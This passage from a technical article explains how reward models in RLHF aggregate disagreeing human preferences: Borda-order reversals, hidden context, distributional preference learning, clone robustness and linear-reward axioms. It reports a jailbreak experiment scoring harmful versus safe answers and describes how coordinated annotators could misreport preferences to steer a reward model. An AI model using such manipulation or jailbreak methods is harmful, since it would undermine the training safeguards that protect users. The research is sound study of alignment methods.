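The fitted scores also predict that 82% would choose red over green, when everyone does, and that 78% would choose blue over green, when 60% do. But each colour's errors cancel when averaged over its comparisons with the other two colours. Red's predicted win rate is the average of 58% and 82%, or 70%, and its true win rate is the average of 40% and 100%, also 70%.

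The same pattern could easily arise with text. Suppose 60% of annotators want blunt criticism of their essay and the other 40% dislike it. They compare a blunt review, a gentle review with specific advice and a gentle review with vague advice. The 60% rank the blunt review first and the 40% rank it last, but everyone prefers the specific review to the vague one. These rankings match those of the five people, with the blunt review in place of blue and the specific one in place of red. The specific review scores highest because it wins every comparison with the vague one, although most annotators prefer the blunt one.

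Red's lead depends on green's share of the pool, g. When the random response is red or blue, blue's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than red's. When the random response is green, red wins every time and blue wins 60% of the time, so red's win rate is 40 points higher. Red therefore has the higher Borda score when 0.4 × g > 0.1 × (1 − g), that is, when green makes up more than 20% of the pool. The table gives the fitted gap for several pools in which red and blue share the remainder equally.

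| Green's share of the pool | Red's score minus blue's | Predicted share choosing red over blue (true share: 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.41 | 40% |
| 10% | −0.21 | 45% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 33% | 0.31 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.76 | 68% |

Nobody's preferences change from one row to the next. A developer could change the ranking of red and blue by sampling from a base policy that writes green more often.

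The same reasoning limits how large a majority the Borda order can overturn. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers y' to y, and every annotator has a consistent ranking. Anyone who ranks y above a third response, and that response above y', must also prefer y to y'. So y's win rate against any third response can exceed that of y' by at most 1 − q, and y can score higher only if the other responses make up more than 2q − 1 of the pool. They must make up more than 20% of the pool to overturn a 60% majority, 50% for a 75% majority, and 80% for a 90% majority. Red's win rate against green exceeds blue's by the full 1 − q, because everyone who prefers red to blue places green between them.

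The limit means a unanimous preference can't be reversed, since other responses can't make up more than 100% of the pool. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda rule respects unanimity but can contradict majorities. The limit offers smaller majorities little protection in practice, because two particular answers are usually a tiny part of what a language model might write. Whether their order flips then depends on how the two answers compare with everything else in the pool.

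Fresh comparisons could correct the error in the colour example. At a tilt strength of 1, training on the fitted scores from an equal pool produces a model that writes red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. Green is then below the 20% threshold, so a reward model fitted to comparisons of the new model's responses would rank blue first. With larger slates, fresh comparisons could instead make a reversal more likely. Both results are calculations from constructed examples, so they don't show which effect would be stronger in a real training run.

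### Two conditions called IIA

RLHF assumes Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as Xu and colleagues argue, but violates Arrow's version, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue.

Under Luce's condition, a fixed set of scores gives the same odds between two options in every slate. If red scores 0.31 above blue, the odds are about 1.36 to 1 in favour of red, whether or not green is in the slate.

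Arrow's IIA requires that a method for combining many people's rankings into one rank red against blue using only how each person ranks those two. Suppose the two people who like red best change their minds about green and now rank red first, blue second and green last. Blue now wins 8 comparisons, red still wins 7 and green wins none, so the fitted scores put blue first. This violates Arrow's IIA, because the group's ranking of red and blue has changed even though no one changed how they rank red against blue.

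Methods other than RLHF also violate Arrow's IIA. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of combining everybody's rankings into a group ranking must violate this condition unless it can override a unanimous preference or lets one person control the outcome.

The example also shows how annotators could manipulate the reward model. Suppose the two people who like red truly rank blue second. If they report this, blue wins by 8 to 7. If they pretend to prefer green to blue, blue's total falls to 6 and red wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way, though their experiments did not test this. It is hard for a single paid annotator, who sees only a few pairs and does not know what the other annotators prefer, but a coordinated group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot could attempt it. *Algorithmic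 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which people gain nothing by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. It also describes the Median-of-MLEs, a learner by Kleine Buening and colleagues under which annotators can gain little by misreporting.

### Hidden context

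The five people disagree because they have different tastes, and the reward model's input does not identify who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can include the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, circumstances such as the date, and passing errors of judgement.

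In their formal model, a response a has a value u(a, z) to an annotator in hidden context z. The annotator always picks the response with the higher value, or picks at random if the values are equal. The reward model is not given z, so the preference share it learns from is an average over all contexts. The Borda theorem applies to this average whatever causes the disagreement.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Better-off students gain slightly, while poorer students may miss information they need to pay for college. This is not a reversal, because the score agrees with the majority, but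 the reward model leaves out how much the information matters to each student.

Their proofs include a case where the reward model's ranking differs from both the majority preference and the ranking by average value. In this case, 60% of annotators value response a at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Response b is valued at 3 by 90% of annotators and at 1 by the remaining 10%, who all value a at 0. Everyone values c at 2. On average a is worth 6, b is worth 2.8 and c is worth 2, and 60% of annotators prefer a to b. But 90% prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c. If the three responses are sampled equally often, the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so the reward model ranks b first.

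Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a response's Borda score equals its percentile among all the responses in the pool, averaged over hidden contexts. An annotator who values a response at 10 therefore adds no more to its score than one who values it at 4, if both rank it first. As a result, people with extreme preferences count for less than they would if the developer averaged values. The researchers regard this as a drawback in the Pell Grant example, but they warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

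The ranking can be right even when annotators disagree. If the hidden context adds random variation to every response's value, independently and with the same spread, the fitted scores rank responses by average value under mild conditions. The majority then also prefers the response with the higher average, so the scores agree with the majority. The ranking can go wrong when annotators disagree about some responses much more than others, as they do about blue and response a.

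### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to find such responses. The reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, it outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. In the categorical version, it outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1.

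To predict a comparison, the model draws one score from each response's distribution and computes the probability that the first is higher. For bell curves with means m and m' and standard deviations s and s', this is

P(y over y') = Φ((m − m') / √(s² + s'²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will choose the better response. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the observed choices as probable as possible, in the same way that ordinary training adjusts the scores.

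The spread represents disagreement among annotators, so it does not shrink as developers collect more comparisons. Comparing a single pair of responses cannot reveal it, because a share of 59% could mean that the two responses are nearly equal or that annotators disagree about them. Comparisons with other responses can separate these explanations. Blue beats both red and green 60% of the time, although everyone prefers red to green. No single score for blue can account for this, but a distribution can. The categorical model reproduces all three preference shares exactly if blue has a 60% chance of a high score and a 40% chance of a low one, and red and green have fixed scores between these two, with red above green.

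This still leaves the developer to choose which colour to favour. Blue's average score may be above or below red's, depending on where red and green sit between blue's two scores, which can't be determined from the comparisons. For some uses, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest the cautious choice of training on a low quantile of each distribution, a score that the response is very likely to exceed. In the colour example, a low quantile would put blue last, although 60% of people prefer it to green. Using a low quantile penalises responses that divide people, so it can move the ranking even further from the majority's.

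DPL can also measure how much hidden context a dataset contains. The researchers compute r², the variation in average score between responses divided by the sum of that variation and the average spread within responses. A value near 1 means that a response's text accounts for nearly all the variation in its score, and lower values suggest that something unrecorded is influencing the annotators. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell described detecting hidden context as the main use of the method. He advised developers who find a high spread to examine their data more closely and try to represent more of the context.

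### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on language-model data from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the standard used in each comparison, so the standard is hidden context.

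In the original data, a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard to apply, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests and most in the harmlessness half aimed to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore picked half of the dataset at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel it by the opposite standard. When asked to apply the same standard as the original annotator, GPT-3.5 agreed with them 63% of the time.

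They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, into several reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues had already collected ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to such prompts, and the team took 187 pairs from these, each with one safe answer and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

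| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, using a low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using a low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

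The reward model trained only on harmlessness almost never preferred the harmful answer, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. Training on both kinds of label gave reasonable accuracy on helpfulness, but the model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs. On jailbreaks, the average scores from DPL did worse than the ordinary scores. The improvement came entirely from using the 0.01 quantile. With the categorical version, this cut failures from 47 pairs to 25 and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

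One test prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The ordinary reward model scored the article above a refusal. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher average score, but with a wider spread, because helpfulness labels favour answering such a request and harmlessness labels favour refusing it. The article therefore scored below the refusal at a low quantile.

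DPL also detected the mixture of standards without any record of which standard each label used. In the mean-and-variance version, r² fell from 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone to 0.53 for both together. The corresponding values for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The experiment shows that one score per response handles conflicting standards badly, but it does not show a reversal. Where the two standards conflict, the labels should divide about evenly between the safe and the harmful answer, so there is no clear majority for the score to contradict. The researchers also created the hidden context themselves, by relabelling data in which the prompt had revealed it. They did not train a chatbot on any of these scores, so the jailbreak rates describe the reward models' judgements, not how often a chatbot would give a harmful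 answer.

Later methods try to use the hidden context as well as detect it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user, so that the reward can differ between people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

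### Taking a majority vote before fitting

Developers who want to follow majorities can have several annotators judge each pair, then include the pair in the loss once, with the majority's choice as the preferred response. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already do this because they regard the minority's votes as noise.

Every preference share then becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the fraction of the pool that it beats by majority vote. If the pool contains equal numbers of each response, the Borda theorem implies that responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first.

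The result holds whenever the majority preferences form a consistent order. If y is above y' in that order, y beats y' and everything that y' beats, so y has more wins in any pool that contains both.

But a majority vote discards the size of the majority. Blue's 60% win over red gets the same label as red's unanimous win over green. Because blue never loses under these labels, its fitted score rises without limit unless developers penalise large scores or stop training early. With majority labels, the gap between two scores no longer indicates what share of annotators would choose each response.

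A small panel's vote also often misses the true majority. If three random annotators vote on blue against red, blue wins only 65% of the time. Suppose many different panels label each pair, and the developer fits the scores to all their verdicts. Blue then gets 65% of the labels against both red and green, while red gets 35% against blue and 100% against green. Red's average is higher, so red still scores above blue. In an equal pool, blue needs more than two thirds of the labels in each of its comparisons to score above red. Panels of five raise its share to 68%, which is just enough.

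### One annotator per pair

Most developers pay for only one opinion on each pair, because a second would double the cost. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this explains why RLHF works so well in practice despite the Borda result. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt, though different annotators may judge different pairs and the choices may even form a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted scores match every majority preference when the majorities form a consistent order. They also prove that if one response beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), it gets the highest score.

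*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports this finding alongside the Borda theorem. They are the same result applied to different data, though they can look contradictory. Xiao and colleagues count majorities among the labels in the dataset. With one annotator per pair, each majority is one person and every preference share in the dataset is 0 or 1, so the Borda order is the same as the Copeland order. The Borda theorem, as applied to the five people, uses the shares in the whole population.

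The difference matters in the colour example. Suppose we pick one of the five people at random for each of the three pairs, with a new pick each time. Red always beats green. There is a 40% chance that red also beats blue and comes first. There is a 36% chance that blue beats both red and green and comes first. In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so all three get the same score. The theorem holds in every case, but red comes first more often than blue.

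If one person judges all three pairs, for example by ranking all three responses, the fitted order is that person's ranking. Blue comes first 60% of the time and red 40%. This amounts to a random dictatorship for each prompt, which is hard to manipulate but makes the outcome depend on who happened to label the prompt.

The theorem also requires every pair of responses to be compared the same number of times. In 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues gave an example in which the fitted model contradicts majority preferences, and Xiao and colleagues note that the example was built by comparing some pairs more often than others. Real datasets cover few of the possible pairs, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model has to generalise from these to responses and prompts that nobody judged.

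Generalisation weakens the explanation that Xiao and colleagues offer for RLHF's success. A network that could score every response independently could copy each annotator's choice. A real network gives similar scores to similar responses, so it combines the choices of many annotators who saw similar pairs. If 60% of them chose the blunt review and 40% the gentle one, the network learns from a share close to 60%, even though no two annotators saw the same pair. Population shares then describe the data better than single votes, and the Borda order can again contradict the majority. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models on held-out annotators suggests that reward models learn mostly from what annotators have in common.

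Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement between RLHF and majorities as largely a by-product of the cost of labels. They advise developers who collect several labels per pair to take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, though they acknowledge that this needs many more annotators and much more data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the single score with a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which gives all the probability to blue in their example.

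## Why does the number of ways to word an answer matter?

Some answers can be worded in far more ways than others. That gives people no reason to prefer one answer to another, but it can still change what a trained model writes, even if annotators only compare pairs. It matters most in methods that use the language model's own probabilities as scores. In ordinary reward learning, it matters when many of the responses that developers draw comparisons from are paraphrases of one answer.

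### Log-probability as the reward

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, merged reward modelling and language-model training into a single step, which they call inclusive learning. The score of a message is the logarithm of the probability that the language model writes it. With this score, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

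P(y over y') = p(y) / (p(y) + p(y'))

where p(y) is the language model's probability of writing y. Training adjusts these probabilities until the formula matches annotators' choices.

The goal is a model that reflects the range of opinion in a population. If two thirds of people prefer one answer, the model should give it about two thirds of the time. One experiment tested this on a single prompt with two possible responses, each one token long (a word or piece of a word). The population preferred one response to the other by 2 to 1, and the model initially gave the more popular one 77% of the time and the other 23%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could not reach the right mix. A weak penalty drove the less popular response towards zero, and a strong one held it near 23%. Inclusive learning raised that response's share to a third.

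Each opinion in that test had only one wording. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu and colleagues also considered the case where one opinion has more wordings than the other. They again used the population in which 60% of people like only type-1 messages and 40% like only type-2 messages. There are ten type-1 messages and m type-2 messages, and the model gives all messages of the same type the same probability.

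In a pair with one message of each type, 60% of annotators choose the type-1 message. With enough comparisons, the fitted probabilities satisfy p(y1) / (p(y1) + p(y2)) = 0.6, so any one type-1 message is 1.5 times as likely as any one type-2 message. Give each type-1 message 3 units of probability and each type-2 message 2 units. The ten type-1 messages then have 30 units in total and the type-2 messages have 2m, so the model writes type 1 with probability

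30 / (30 + 2m) = 15 / (15 + m)

At m = 10 this is 60%, as intended. At m = 100 it is 13%, although the annotators' preferences are unchanged and the model still predicts every pairwise choice correctly. Type 1 falls below half once m exceeds 15.

The cause is again independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under inclusive learning, the model's output probabilities are the logit model's prediction of what people would choose from a slate of every possible message. Each extra wording of type 2 takes a further share of the predicted choices, as a new bus colour would. Having annotators compare only pairs does not prevent this error, because it arises in the prediction for the full slate, which they never see.

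Ordinary reward learning from pairs avoids this problem. It scores each type-1 message 0.41 higher than each type-2 message, and training multiplies the base policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. If 20% of the base policy's messages are type 2, their total probability after training is the same whether that 20% is spread over ten wordings or a thousand. DPO also avoids the problem, because its scores are relative to the base policy.

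### Sequence likelihood calibration

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a related method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), to human feedback. For each comparison, the loss is

max(0, δ − ln p(preferred) + ln p(rejected)) − λ ln p(reference)

The first term is zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by at least δ. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the model for keeping a reference answer likely, which stops it from drifting too far.

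Xu and colleagues proved that SLiC fails in the same way: for a large enough set of comparisons, type 1's probability approaches zero as m grows. They gave no formula for smaller m, but one follows from the first term of the loss. Write d for ln p(y1) − ln p(y2). When 60% of annotators choose y1, the average loss is

0.6 × max(0, δ − d) + 0.4 × max(0, δ + d)

Between −δ and δ this equals δ − 0.2d, which falls as d rises. It rises again above δ, so the minimum is at d = δ. Each type-1 message ends up e^δ times as likely as each type-2 message, whether the majority is 60% or 90%. With the margin of 1 that Zhao and colleagues used, the factor is about 2.7, and the model writes type 1 with probability 27.2 / (27.2 + m).

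The table compares the three methods, assuming plentiful comparisons and ignoring the terms that keep inclusive learning and SLiC close to their starting point. The last column uses a tilt strength of 1 and a base policy that writes a type 1 response 80% of the time.

| Number of type-2 messages | Inclusive learning | SLiC, margin of 1 | Reward model fitted to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 86% |
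| 100 | 13% | 21% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 86% |

### A bias toward longer answers?

The number of ways to word an answer grows quickly with its length, so Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favour long answers. They imagine one idea that takes about ten words to express and another that takes about a thousand. The longer one has many more roughly equivalent wordings, so the trained model would tend to express it even if 60% of people prefer the shorter one.

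A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose every word is a choice between two equally good options, and the base policy is equally likely to express either idea. The short answer then has about a thousand wordings, and the long one has about 10^301. Any particular short wording is therefore more likely than any particular long one, by about 686 on the log scale. The loss is almost zero when an annotator picks the short answer, because the model already favours that wording, and about 686 when an annotator picks the long one. Training therefore pushes the long wording up each time someone chooses it, but does almost nothing when someone chooses the short one.

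The calculation exaggerates the effect on a real model. It assumes that the model learns to treat all wordings of an idea alike, although annotators see only a tiny fraction of them. With a limited number of comparisons, the terms that keep the model close to its starting point also reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues did not test how much bias remains.

Zhao and colleagues had published relevant evidence several months before this prediction. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. Its summaries averaged about 24 words before SLiC and between 37 and 41 words afterwards. The variant that trains directly on the annotators' comparisons produced the longest summaries. Their length kept rising throughout training, so the team had to pick a checkpoint from partway through. They suspected that the cause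 was the summaries in the dataset, which other models had written.

Xu and colleagues predicted a change in this direction, but there are other explanations. Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF model, trained with a separate reward model, also lengthened its summaries, from about 25 words to 33. When Zhao and colleagues continued ordinary training on the summaries that annotators had preferred, the average length rose to 31 words. Both results suggest that annotators liked longer summaries, at least on this task. SLiC lengthened summaries more than either method, but the models and training settings also differed. A cleaner test would compare SLiC with DPO on the same data, using prompts where most annotators prefer the shorter of two answers.

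SLiC also did well on the usual measures. Raters who saw four summaries of each post chose SLiC's as the best 73% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC still did better than the model before SLiC when they compared summaries of similar length. Their best version used a ranking model that reads two summaries together and picks one. This model agreed with annotators slightly more often than a reward model did (73.2% against 71.3%), and it does not have to give each summary a fixed score. But the language model trained on its choices still has one probability for each summary, so the constraint still applies to the language model.

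### Paraphrases in the comparison pool

Ordinary reward learning avoids the problem with output probabilities, but the mix of responses in the comparison pool still affects it. The fitted scores follow the Borda order, which ranks responses by their win rates against the pool. If the pool contains ten paraphrases of one answer, beating that answer counts ten times.

Adding paraphrases of an answer can change the ranking of the other responses if each one increases the answer's total share of the pool, but not if they divide a fixed share among themselves. Halpern and colleagues explain that such crowding is common in practice because a language model's output tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, with small variations in phrasing, order and length. How many variants of each end up in the pool depends partly on how developers sample and filter responses, which has little to do with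 what people prefer.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns this concern into a formal condition. It adapts independence of clones, which Tideman proposed for elections in 1987. Under that condition, adding a near-copy of a candidate must not change who wins, except that one copy may replace another. Reward learning uses all the scores, so the paper's version requires every score to stay about the same when a near-copy of an answer is added.

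They represent each response as a point in space, for example by an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool and every tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

- every response already in the pool keeps its old score to within δ
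- the new response gets a score within δ of its neighbour's

The condition assumes that the data show the true preference shares before and after the addition, so random error in a small sample does not count as a violation.

### Why Bradley–Terry fitting fails the condition

Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with three responses and three groups of annotators. From best to worst, 40% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and favours the higher-ranked of two adjacent responses by odds of 10 to 1. In the table, a response's total is the sum of its win rates against everything in the pool, counting the comparison with itself as half a win.

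| Response | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Total with one copy of c | Total with two copies of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 64% | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 36% | – | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 55% | 36% | – | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With one copy of c in the pool, a has the highest total. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, because b beats c more often than a does and c now counts twice. In the best-fitting scores, a is 0.12 above b before the copy is added and 0.10 below b afterwards, although 64% of people still choose a over b.

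Developers can deal with exact copies by merging their data before fitting, but merging only exact copies does not meet the condition. If someone replaces one adjective in the second copy of c with a synonym, the two texts no longer match, so the second copy counts in full and the ranking flips again. An arbitrarily small change in wording still causes a large jump in the scores.

The same weakness makes manipulation possible. An annotator who wants b to win has to misreport preferences, as in the colour example, but someone who can add responses to the pool can help b by adding paraphrases of c. Developers can also change the result by accident when they add new responses to an old dataset.

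### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the space it represents. Let S be the space of all possible responses. The weight w(y) is the fraction of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. A response with many close neighbours shares its region with them and gets a small weight. The weighted loss is

− sum over pairs of w(y) w(y') P(y over y') ln σ(r(y) − r(y')) + (λ/2) × sum of w(y) r(y)²

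where the first sum includes each pair in both orders. The second term is the small penalty that keeps the scores finite, with λ setting its strength.

One illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Each response's weight is the area of the square that is closer to it than to any other response, which gives weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) cuts that response's own weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, because the copy is also closest to some of the area previously assigned to the other two corners. The closer the copy is to the original, the smaller this increase. If the two copies of c share a weight of one third, a comes first again.

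The team proves that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinion changes smoothly with a response's position in the space. They also prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their win rate, with each opponent counted according to its weight.

The weighted method therefore still follows a Borda rule. It replaces the pool that the base policy produced with an even spread over S, and the resulting ranking can still contradict a majority. In the example of the three essay reviews, the specific review would still score above the blunt one whenever the vague review's weight exceeds 20%, even though 60% of annotators prefer the blunt one. The method prevents reversals caused by paraphrases, but not those caused by the Borda rule itself.

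### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o-mini write short descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and had the same model play three types of annotator. The first type, 40% of the population, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and very uninterested in food. The second, 30%, ranked food first, then romance, then art. The third, also 30%, ranked art first, then food, then romance.

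They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the original dataset, they drew the topic of each description at random from food, art and romance. In the other, they added "restaurants" as a near-duplicate of food, which raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. Then they trained neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions.

The standard reward model gave romance the highest average score on the original data and art the highest on the data with restaurants, as expected from the Borda totals. If every simulated annotator follows their stated ranking, 70% prefer romance to art, but 70% prefer art to food and only 40% prefer romance to food. Doubling the number of food descriptions therefore raises art's Borda total more than romance's. The weighted model gave each topic about the same average score on both datasets.

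The experiment is closer to practice than the theory, because each description appears in only one comparison, whereas the proofs assume many comparisons of every pair. It is still a constructed case, because the annotators' tastes match the pattern in the proof and one language model both wrote and judged the descriptions. The researchers say that the experiment does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice, and that ordinary answers to the prompt might not fall into such distinct topics. They did not train a language model on either set of scores.

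### Choosing the measure of similarity

To use the weighted loss, a developer has to choose an embedding, a distance measure and the space S. Halpern and colleagues, including all three of the clone paper's authors, acknowledge in their survey that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices. In the Paris experiment, the researchers used a unit cube in the embedding space as S, and they report similar results for other choices of S.

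Different embeddings can produce different rankings. An embedding that spreads the three essay reviews evenly gives the vague one a weight of a third, above the 20% threshold, so the specific review comes first. An embedding that treats the vague review as a minor variation might give it 10%, below the threshold, so the blunt review comes first. Both embeddings could satisfy the theorem, so a developer cannot use robustness to clones to choose between them.

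Whether two answers count as duplicates can depend on what the developer cares about. One may give medical advice bluntly and the other give the same advice kindly. They are duplicates when checking facts, but a patient may care a great deal about the difference. Choosing the groups in a nested logit model raises the same difficulty.

The smoothness assumption can also fail. An embedding that mostly captures topic and style may place "take this with food" very close to "do not take this with food", though annotators would judge them very differently. The correct answer would then lose weight because it shared a region with its opposite. A garbled answer far from all the others could represent a large region and count heavily as an opponent, even though beating it is weak evidence of a response's quality.

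Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses into clusters before fitting the reward model, so that each cluster has enough comparisons to estimate its preference shares. They note that some clusters could still be near-duplicates of each other, and they do not settle how different ways of clustering would affect the scores.

Replacing the Borda rule does not fully remove the issue. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies do not affect maximal lotteries, but a near-copy can change the result however close it is to the original. For example, if one response beats all others, the lottery gives it all the probability. If we then add a paraphrase that 50.1% of annotators prefer to the original, and that also beats every other response, all the probability moves to the paraphrase. This change is harmless because the model still expresses the same idea.

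## Can the reward rank a response below one that every annotator likes less?

Yes, because a reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights. If the model could score each response independently, the fitted scores would follow the Borda order, which never reverses a unanimous preference. But theorists have constructed cases where the shared weights that best fit the comparisons rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

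### Fixed features and one set of weights

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* analyses the simplest model with shared weights. Each response y has a fixed list of d numbers, its features, and the reward model has one weight for each feature. The score is the weighted total:

r(y) = θ1 × x1(y) + θ2 × x2(y) + … + θd × xd(y)

A developer builds a model like this by freezing a language model, treating the numbers in its last layer as features and training only a final layer on top of them. Each annotator also has a private set of weights for these features and always picks the response with the higher weighted total. Every annotator compares every pair, so neither noise nor missing data can explain a wrong ranking.

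Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the features line up in some special way. With more responses, most rankings are impossible. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, which is two of the six possible rankings.

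Voting theory supplies two requirements for the fitted scores. Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, requires y to score above y' whenever every annotator prefers y. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to give the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it.

Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, argue that unanimity matters more when a model is trained on a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each principle then acts as a voter, so a reward model that violates unanimity can score a response above one that is better on every principle.

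The main theorem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* is that fitting a linear reward can violate both requirements. It covers any loss that is convex in the score gap and lower at some gap than at zero, if the loss is also either strictly convex or never falls as the rejected response's score rises relative to the preferred one's. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, as do the hinge and exponential losses common in machine learning. The theorem proves that failures exist for some sets of responses and annotators, but not how common they are.

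### Six responses and two features

The proof uses six responses with two features each. It leaves some of the numbers open, so the example below fixes them. Here the first feature is detail and the second is clarity, both measured relative to response c. Two thirds of annotators have weights (1, 4), so they like both features but care four times as much about clarity. The other third have weights (−1, 0), so they dislike detail and ignore clarity.

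| Response | Detail, clarity | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a' | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b' | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c' | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The two groups disagree about every pair except c and c'. Everyone prefers c', which is slightly clearer and slightly less detailed than c. But the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at weights of about 0.42 on detail and 0.09 on clarity, which rank c' below c. This violates unanimity. It also violates majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and weights of 1 on detail and 4 on clarity would reproduce it.

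The published proof gives (1, 1) as the larger group's weights, which would make that group prefer c to c'. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it is enough to prove the theorem.

The fitted weight on clarity is small because of the other comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a, b and c alone shows why. In each pair, two thirds of annotators choose the more detailed response, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The three gaps cannot all be 0.69, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best fit puts a gap of 0.47 between a and b and the same between b and c. Since a and b differ only by one unit of detail, the weight on detail is 0.47. The gap between b and c comes from one unit of detail plus one unit of clarity, and detail already accounts for all of it, so the weight on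 clarity is zero. Most annotators care about clarity above all, but the data record only which response each annotator chose, not how strongly they weight each feature.

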